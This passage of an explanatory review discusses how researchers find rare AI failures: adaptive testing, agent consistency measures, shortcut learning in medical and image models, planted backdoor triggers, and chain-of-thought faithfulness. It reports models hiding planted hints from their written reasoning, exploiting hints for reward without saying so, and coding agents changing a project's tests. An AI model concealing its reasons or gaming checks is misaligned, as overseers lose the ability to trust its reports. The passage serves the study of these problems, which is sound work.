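The fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. If 82% of the failures contain it, its probability rises to about 11% after one round and 55% after the ten rounds that Kim and colleagues used.

They then mixed the learned probabilities with the original ones, with a weight of at least 10% on the original ones, so every variant could still be drawn, including one that caused a failure for some unrelated reason. Finally, they reweighted the results to estimate how often the model would fail if every variant were equally likely to be drawn.

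For Gemini on the fruit problems, this method needed up to 156 times fewer queries than random testing to reach the same precision. The largest reduction for any other combination of model and template was about 17-fold, and there was hardly any reduction on a set of popcorn problems where Gemini's failures were common and scattered.

The method also needs failures, because a batch without any leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model fails on one problem in a million, ten batches of 100,000 problems have only a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. The lowest nonzero failure rate that Kim and colleagues measured was 0.017%, still 17 times the five-nines level.

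### Differences that a benchmark score hides

On a template about remoras, a kind of fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate with sixteen votes. Their failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4, at 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. A test with 1,000 problems would probably not reveal this difference, since even Qwen would have a 54% chance of passing without a failure.

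The ranking changed between templates. On problems about dice odds, Qwen failed 7.2% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 2.6% and Gemini 0.34%. A model's failure rate on one narrow task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, even when both are school arithmetic.

None of the three models was a leading one even when Kim and colleagues tested them, and the researchers write that computing costs kept them from using larger models. A leading model today would probably calculate 2/7 of 84 correctly. It is an open question whether its remaining failures, on harder problems, are as concentrated.

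### Agents that succeed on some attempts

Kim and colleagues used voting to remove most of the variation between attempts. That variation matters for an agent that changes airline bookings, because the customer usually gets only one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues measured the variation for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest.

The researchers tested agents on GAIA, which has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files, and on τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also tested five rewordings of each request, changed the format of the data that the tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

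Their measure of outcome consistency starts from $\hat p_t$, the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$. The measure averages this over all $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+(2\hat p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

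If an agent solves a task four times in five, $\hat p_t$ is 0.8 and the consistency is $(1.6-1)^2$, or 0.36. If it solves the task three times in five, the consistency is 0.04. The consistency is 1 if the agent always solves the task or never solves it.

Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while a second agent solves each task 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. An airline could have its staff handle the 20 kinds of request the first agent fails on, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which might fail on any request.

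With only five attempts per task, this measure makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five attempts often split unevenly by chance.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into one reliability score. They leave safety out because averaging could hide rare catastrophes. For example, an agent that causes severe harm in 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, that harm would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, which a slight improvement in consistency would cancel out. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating safety as a requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other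 scores are.

### What improved and what barely moved

Over the two years of releases in the study, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows moderate gains in structured settings such as airline service and hardly any on open-ended tasks.

The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration also improved, so agents that reported 80% confidence came closer to being right 80% of the time. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rewording a request still lowered some models' accuracy considerably.

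Outcome consistency stayed low and barely improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts.

Agents also made less progress on discrimination, which is whether an agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Discrimination is therefore more useful than calibration to someone worried about rare failures.

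The fall in violations is good evidence only about common violations. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, and a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 12% chance of appearing in them. The violation count also depends on another language model, GPT-4o, which judged whether each run broke a rule. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may be unreliable.

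### Whether enough capability makes an agent reliable

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that separate reliability measures are redundant because an agent that gets everything right is necessarily consistent, so developers could just keep raising accuracy. They agree that the measures would be redundant at 100% accuracy, but reply that agents are far from that on realistic tasks and will probably stay there, because researchers write harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as in the airline example. An agent can also be accurate on a benchmark's wording and much less accurate on a slightly different one.

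For consistency alone, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with average accuracy $a$ must have

$$C_{\text{out}}\ge(2a-1)^2.$$

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

An agent that is 99% accurate on a set of tasks must be consistent on them, so measuring consistency separately adds little.

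But consistency does not rule out a rare and severe failure. With voting, gpt-oss-20b got more than 99.9% of the juggling problems right, so it was highly consistent, and most of its few failures involved the same fraction. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task. Such a failure is at least easy to reproduce and repair once someone has found it. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could retrain a model on the values that their method identifies.

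### Coding agents in late 2026

Newer models' results still vary between attempts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026 on 100 programming tasks, running each task five times per model. Experienced engineers wrote the tasks, which require changes to large codebases, and graders gave partial credit for incomplete solutions. The three models with the highest average scores had these results.

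| Model | Average score | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it fully solved on every attempt. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who has to rely on a single attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

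The average scores hardly changed from one round of attempts to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest average of all seven models, with a margin of 0.4 points, but its results on individual tasks varied the most. Its average stayed steady because good and bad attempts canceled out over 100 tasks. So a stable benchmark score is no evidence that a user will get consistent results.

A higher average also doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task. On one task, about what should happen when someone cancels a queued job, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose benchmark average was 32.5%, scored 75.6% on the same task.

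On some tasks, an agent scored zero if it broke certain rules, for example by changing the project's own tests, whatever else it got right. Agents broke such a rule in 80 of 3,495 runs. In another 274, the graders capped the score because the solution lacked something essential. These rules make the score reflect the severity of a failure. With partial credit alone, an agent could have offset a change that no maintainer would accept by doing most of the task well.

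Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the tasks because they were difficult for leading models, so the results don't show how often these models fail at everyday programming. They also excluded runs that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, and repeated them. A user whose agent ran out of steps would probably count that as a failure.

Two other studies from October 2026 also found that results varied between attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. When the researchers repeated recorded runs, unstable passes tended to get worse and unstable failures tended to get better, so the overall average hardly changed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* measured an outcome consistency of 0.86 over four tasks, but 0.73 on the least reliable one.

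### Medical questions with the image removed

Changing a question can expose a shortcut that repeating it can't, because a model that uses a shortcut may give the same right answer every time. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) changed picture questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* and tested six models, including GPT-5, which was then new.

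When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. A patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis, so a high score without images is not necessarily a fault in the model. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

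To find out how GPT-5 answered questions without their images, Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, even though the change should make guessing easier. The model had probably learned which answers tend to go with which sets of options. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, so it did use the images when it had them.

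In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They caution that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Even on the altered questions, newer models did modestly better than older ones.

Later models had a similar weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of picture and video questions. Without the pictures, the models kept 70 to 80% of their original accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions with the same quirks as the training questions, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists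 by more than 10% on average, even though it could not take an X-ray as input.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The drop probably exaggerates the problem, because the procedure also removes questions that were easy or that a model guessed correctly.

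Images can also go missing in ordinary use, for example when an upload fails. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three models for a diagnosis from a missing medical image and varied the description of the patient. When the request mentioned a "skin mole" and gave no other details, Claude Opus 4.7 declined all 100 times. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, 94 of 100 times. For a white woman of the same age, it did so five times. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the request about the man, the model again declined all 100 times.

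This failure required a missing image, a particular word and a particular kind of patient, much as the hypothetical dam's failure required a gale during a drought. The three models did not all behave this way. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every description of a patient, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always declined. Vohra also told the models that an image was attached and required answers in a fixed format, so the rates might differ in ordinary conversation. The immediate harm would usually be an unnecessary scare and an examination.

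The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the error. In 62 of the 94 melanoma diagnoses, the reasoning acknowledged that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still named the disease. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have counted those responses as refusals. A tester who happened to write "lesion" would have seen no failures in 100 responses. By the rule of three, that result limits the failure rate for that request to about 3%, but not for the same request with the word "mole".

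## Experiments that plant a defect in a classifier and test whether explanations reveal it

To measure how often explanations miss a defect, researchers need models with known defects. The simplest way to get one is to plant a defect, and image classifiers are convenient because researchers can do this just by adding a mark to the training pictures.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays, without being told that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The experiment tests whether explanations would reveal this.

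### Training models to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and naming a dog's breed. They altered the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background instead.

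They then checked that each model had really learned to rely on the planted signal, using what they call a spurious score:

$$\text{score}=\Pr\big(f(x\text{ with the signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\ne j\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for an image $x$ without the signal, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to the older age groups. If adding the tag changes its answer to "before puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as defective if its score for a signal was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1 in every class. The experiment therefore covers only models that depend heavily on the signal.

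They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution.** The four methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (which keeps only positive contributions as it works backward through the network).
- **Concept activation.** A method called TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images.
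- **Training-point ranking.** This is another name for training-data attribution, for which the researchers used a method called influence functions.

### Explanations of tagged and untagged X-rays

For feature attribution, the researchers used a standard measure of image similarity to compare saliency maps. The measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

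| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: defective model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern: both models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: both models' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
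| False alarm, variant: normal model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high number is good only in the first row, where it means that someone who explains a tagged image will see the tag highlighted. In the second row, it means that a defective model looks normal to someone who has only untagged images. In the last two rows, it means that a normal model looks defective.

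All four methods highlighted the tag when the defective model was given a tagged image. But they also highlighted it considerably in normal models, which ignore it. With plain gradients, the defective model's map was only slightly closer to the ideal than the normal model's (0.65 against 0.56). On the dog pictures, the normal model's map was closer (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model relied on it.

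The blur was much harder to find. Even for blurred hand X-rays, the explanation maps from defective models had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal map.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the user supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV showed that the defective models depended on it, but it failed on the blur. When the user tested only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, TCAV showed no statistically significant difference between normal and defective models. The researchers also tested a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

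Training-point ranking also required a test image that contained the signal. For such an image, the top-ranked training images from a defective model tended to contain the signal too, which would be a useful clue. However, more of these training images also came from the correct class, which an engineer could take as a sign that the model was working well.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar test with different methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. The task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and the planted signals were a tag, bright vertical lines and a dark area across the bottom of the image. They added a signal to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. As that share rose, the models became less trustworthy but scored better on test data with the same signal, reaching an AUC of almost 1 at 100%.

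SHAP was very good at detecting the tag but struggled with the lines. It divides an image into patches, and the tag was small enough to fit inside one. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations, did best overall. Guided Backprop did poorly, giving similar results whether or not the model relied on the signal, which agrees with the false alarms in the earlier study. Sun and colleagues measured detection only on images where adding the signal changed the model's answer, so their encouraging results don't show that an engineer would pick those images to explain.

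### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Each participant saw the model's predictions, alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

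| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Defective model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had no warning did not conclusively reject the defective model with any type of explanation. Those with a warning rejected it only when they had TCAV.

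SmoothGrad and TCAV did make people somewhat more doubtful of the defective model, though. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave it a median rating of 4, while those who saw one of these explanations gave it a 3, one point below their rating for the normal model. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people choose between them. A 3 is also the middle of the scale, and a company in a hurry might well release a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

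About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 99 of the 200 had little or no familiarity with the field. Specialists auditing a medical model might do better, especially if they could choose which images to examine.

### Using a good model for comparison

For three of the four attribution methods, the cause-for-concern score was between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers count as weak similarity. The normal and defective models therefore had rather different saliency maps for X-rays without a tag. This difference seems to offer a way to detect the defect without knowing about the tag.

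The engineer in the example, however, has only one model, so there is no normal model's map to compare with its map. Even having one normal model might not be enough, because two normal models that started from different random numbers could also produce different maps. The cause-for-concern score never compares normal models with one another, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the defect.

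Denain and Steinhardt (2022) made this comparison in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 normal ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones. For each method, they calculated an anomaly score:

$$A=\frac{\text{average distance from the tested model's map to the normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}.$$

They averaged this over 50 ordinary test pictures and counted a model as detected if its score was higher than that of every normal model. The methods detected nearly all the models whose benchmark accuracy was already noticeably low, but a developer would not need an explanation to find those. Results were mixed for the models with subtler defects, as the table shows. (A caricature is a synthetic picture of what one layer of the network responds to in an image.)

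| Defect | Models tested | Detected by Integrated Gradients | Detected by Guided Backprop | Detected by caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted pixel pattern triggers wrong answers | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Some or all training pictures had the class number printed on them | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

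Integrated Gradients detected all four models trained on pictures with class numbers printed on them, even when the test pictures had no numbers. So differences in explanations of ordinary inputs can be evidence of a shortcut. But no method worked for every defect, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

An auditor with a dozen known good models for the same task could also use one of those instead. Comparing a new model with known good ones would be more useful if the new model were better than anything before it, but Denain and Steinhardt point out that such a model may differ from older ones for harmless reasons. They also designed the test to be easy by using nearly identical normal models, so they regard the failures as stronger evidence than the successes.

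### Training a second model to read the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues. They argue that explanations often contain information about unknown defects, even if people can't see it.

They first criticize the similarity scores. In a toy task, they built some artificial saliency maps that were ideal by design and others that were pure noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them.

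Their own measure uses a classifier in place of a human reader. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on the remaining 60 models' explanations of new images. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

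The hardest images neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. The table gives the range of accuracy on these images across three signals (a square, a stripe and random noise).

| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | 3D shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 59–69% | 98–100% |
| Influential training examples | 71–86% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 58–65% | 56–64% |

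For the 3D shapes, a single saliency map of an unrelated, unmarked image was nearly always enough to identify a defective model, though Cardozo and colleagues report that a person would see nothing obviously wrong in these maps. Their artificial ideal maps gave only 49% on such images, because an ideal map shows what the model is using, and in their toy setup defective and normal models both used the shape itself. The real maps must therefore have contained some side effect of learning the shortcut, rather than a description of the shortcut itself.

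This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces far from the inputs it was learned on, and it weakens the claim that explanations of ordinary inputs contain nothing useful. The approach has a serious problem as an auditing method, because although the explanation method used no information about the defect, someone had to make 70 models with that same defect to train the classifier. The main experiments don't test whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect a model that relies on squares. The images were also simple computer-generated shapes, and the classifier would only label a model "defective" or "normal", without indicating what to fix.

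### How researchers found the horse tag and the COVID-19 markers

Explanations have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. In the paper, two image classifiers did very well at recognizing horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Saliency maps of one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider, but maps of the other, an older kind of classifier, highlighted a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner.

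About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed. The researchers confirmed the defect by editing images. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's recognition of horses, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

This shortcut was easy to find, partly because one horse picture in five had the tag. Someone who explains ten randomly chosen horse pictures would have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture, compared with 0.1% if only one in 10,000 had the tag. The tag was also visible and far from the horse, and seeing that it was irrelevant took no expertise, whereas recognizing that the asthma rule was wrong took medical knowledge. The contrast with the neural network also helped.

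That neural network had its own shortcut. The software had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and airplane pictures usually got a plain blue border from the sky. The network had learned to use this border. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected saliency maps for all 20 classes by hand, but found it with SpRAy, a program that groups similar saliency maps so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of images. SpRAy succeeded in revealing an unsuspected defect, but the defect again affected many pictures.

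DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined a more consequential case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources could therefore predict the diagnosis. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

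Saliency maps suggested why, often highlighting the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it also added and removed markers.

Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The highlighted letters alone would have been weak evidence that the model used the markers, because saliency maps often highlight a tag that a model does not use.

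The researchers already knew from the drop in performance that something was wrong, and they knew where to look from how the data had been assembled. The differences between sources also appeared throughout the data, so almost any choice of images to explain would have included some. But DeGrave and colleagues make a strong argument that explanations can reveal problems that testing at other hospitals misses. Some shortcuts, such as relying on how patients are positioned, also work at the new hospital, so the test score there stays high despite them.

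Saliency maps are less suited to shortcuts that affect a whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. These differences, like the planted blur, have no single location to highlight. The researchers found them with programs that each test the data for one specified shortcut. This avoids the problems of saliency maps, but somebody has to think of a shortcut, such as sharpness, before a program can test for it. The researchers found neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

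### Newer methods

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested SpRAy and several methods for correcting shortcuts. They used small data sets in which almost every example contained the shortcut, as can happen with medical data. SpRAy had trouble when the features were complex or examples without the shortcut were very scarce. Correction methods based on explanations still generally worked better than the alternatives.

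The most consistent of these experiments used counterfactual explanations, which change an image just enough to change the model's answer. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) explains how these can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. If the smallest change that stops a model from answering "horse" is to erase a tag in the image and leave the horse, the model is using the tag. The user doesn't have to name the tag in advance, but does have to recognize that the change is irrelevant to the task. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that feature attribution can miss some kinds of shortcut, including sensitivity to geometric changes in the image. It also reports that making models larger doesn't by itself solve the problem.

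Other researchers are trying to recognize shortcuts automatically. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one patch of an image at a time and checks whether the patches that matter most lie outside a box around the object. This would catch the photographer's tag but could miss a misleading mark on the horse itself. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks inside the network for features that a class depends on but that rarely occur with it in unbiased images. The method found such features for freight cars and hummingbirds in a standard image model without anyone labeling them. The first method replaces human judgment with the object's location, and the second with how often features and objects really occur together.

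### Common defects and rare ones

Adebayo and colleagues planted their tag in a whole class of training images, and the horse and COVID-19 shortcuts were also common. When a model uses a shortcut on many inputs, signs of it appear in many explanations, sometimes even for inputs without the shortcut. But as the two dam controllers show, a failure confined to rare inputs can leave no sign in explanations of other inputs. These experiments provide little evidence about how often that happens in real networks.

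Denain and Steinhardt ran the closest test, using three models that were each trained without one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The models' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they misclassified every picture of the missing class. No method detected any of these models in the main test, where 50 random pictures would have only about a 5% chance of including the missing class if all classes were equally common. Even when the researchers explained pictures from the missing class, most methods did little better than chance at distinguishing those pictures from ordinary ones. Calculating accuracy separately for each class would have revealed the failure.

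Models can learn shortcuts that appear in very few training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a handful of images in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000. For some patterns, one to three examples were enough for the network to associate the pattern with a class. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but it fell considerably when the researchers added the pattern to them. The paper also cites an accidental case from earlier work, in which a training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

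A test set probably wouldn't contain such a trigger, and neither would a random selection of images to explain. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have found relatively few previously unknown bugs partly because they depend on existing data. They recommend testing tools that generate their own inputs from the network, which could in principle produce a trigger that no data set contains.

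Yang and colleagues found a visible trace of one rare pattern without explaining any image. In a simple network for reading handwritten digits, they plotted the largest weight attached to each pixel. The pattern was in the top left corner, where the pixels had almost no weight when training included no altered images. That corner became steadily more prominent as the number of altered images rose from 10 to 100 to 2,000. This worked because each weight in the network's first layer belongs to a particular pixel, and the researchers knew which corner to look at. They did not test whether someone unaware of the pattern would have noticed it.

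## Experiments on reasoning text and interpretability tools for language models

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which the image classifiers in the planted-defect experiments could not do. If that text contained the real reasons for an answer, a reader could spot a shortcut in it. Researchers test this much as Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, by planting a known influence and checking whether it appears in the explanation.

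### Planting a hint in a question

The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to another option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. The usual measure of faithfulness is

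$$\frac{\text{answers that switch to the hinted option and acknowledge the hint}}{\text{answers that switch to the hinted option}}.$$

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space. When further training made models exploit hints to get higher scores, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

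*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers also traced the computation inside the model. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, with several steps ending in 4, but it had worked backward from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

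A model's stated reasoning can also be inaccurate when nobody has planted a hint. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Someone using that description to predict the model's errors would look for mistakes in carrying.

### How often newer models mention the hint

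Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints they used between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These figures depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 responses, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

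The most recent measurement covers eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. They planted a wrong answer in metadata next to each question. Since a model sometimes picks that answer anyway, they subtracted the rate at which it did so without a hint:

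$$\Delta=\text{rate of following the hint without mentioning it}-\text{rate of choosing that option with no hint}.$$

The result was positive for all eleven models and ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning the hint on at least 38% of the questions. *Value Leakage* (2026) notes that OpenAI also reported unfaithful reasoning by GPT-5.5 in cases where hints affected its answers.

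The results were much better when the model had to calculate the hinted answer. One such hint was (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, starting with A = 0. This gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, which is option C. Most models hardly ever followed these hints without showing the calculation. For GPT-5.5, $\Delta$ fell to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but its reasoning nearly always included the calculation.

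A likely explanation is that some calculations are too long for a model to complete without writing down intermediate steps. That would make reasoning text useful for catching failures that require elaborate planning. But Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead be less likely to follow a hint when they have to work it out. The first explanation also doesn't cover failures that need no intermediate steps, such as misplacing a decimal point or diagnosing melanoma because a request contains the word "mole".

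### Influences that arrive through a tool

The hints in these studies were part of the prompt, but an agent also reads emails, web pages and database records while it works. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location of a hint matters. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. Either the user's message or the result of a tool call also contained information about the user's political views. This information either stated the views outright or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model could infer them.

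The researchers took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models tested, this happened less often when the user's views came through a tool instead of a message, and less often when the model had to infer them. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference.

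This makes it harder to catch an agent's rare failures by reading its reasoning. Testers can plan the wording of requests, but they can't anticipate every document an agent will retrieve, and the reasoning is less likely to mention that a retrieved document affected the answer.

### Whether the hint test is fair

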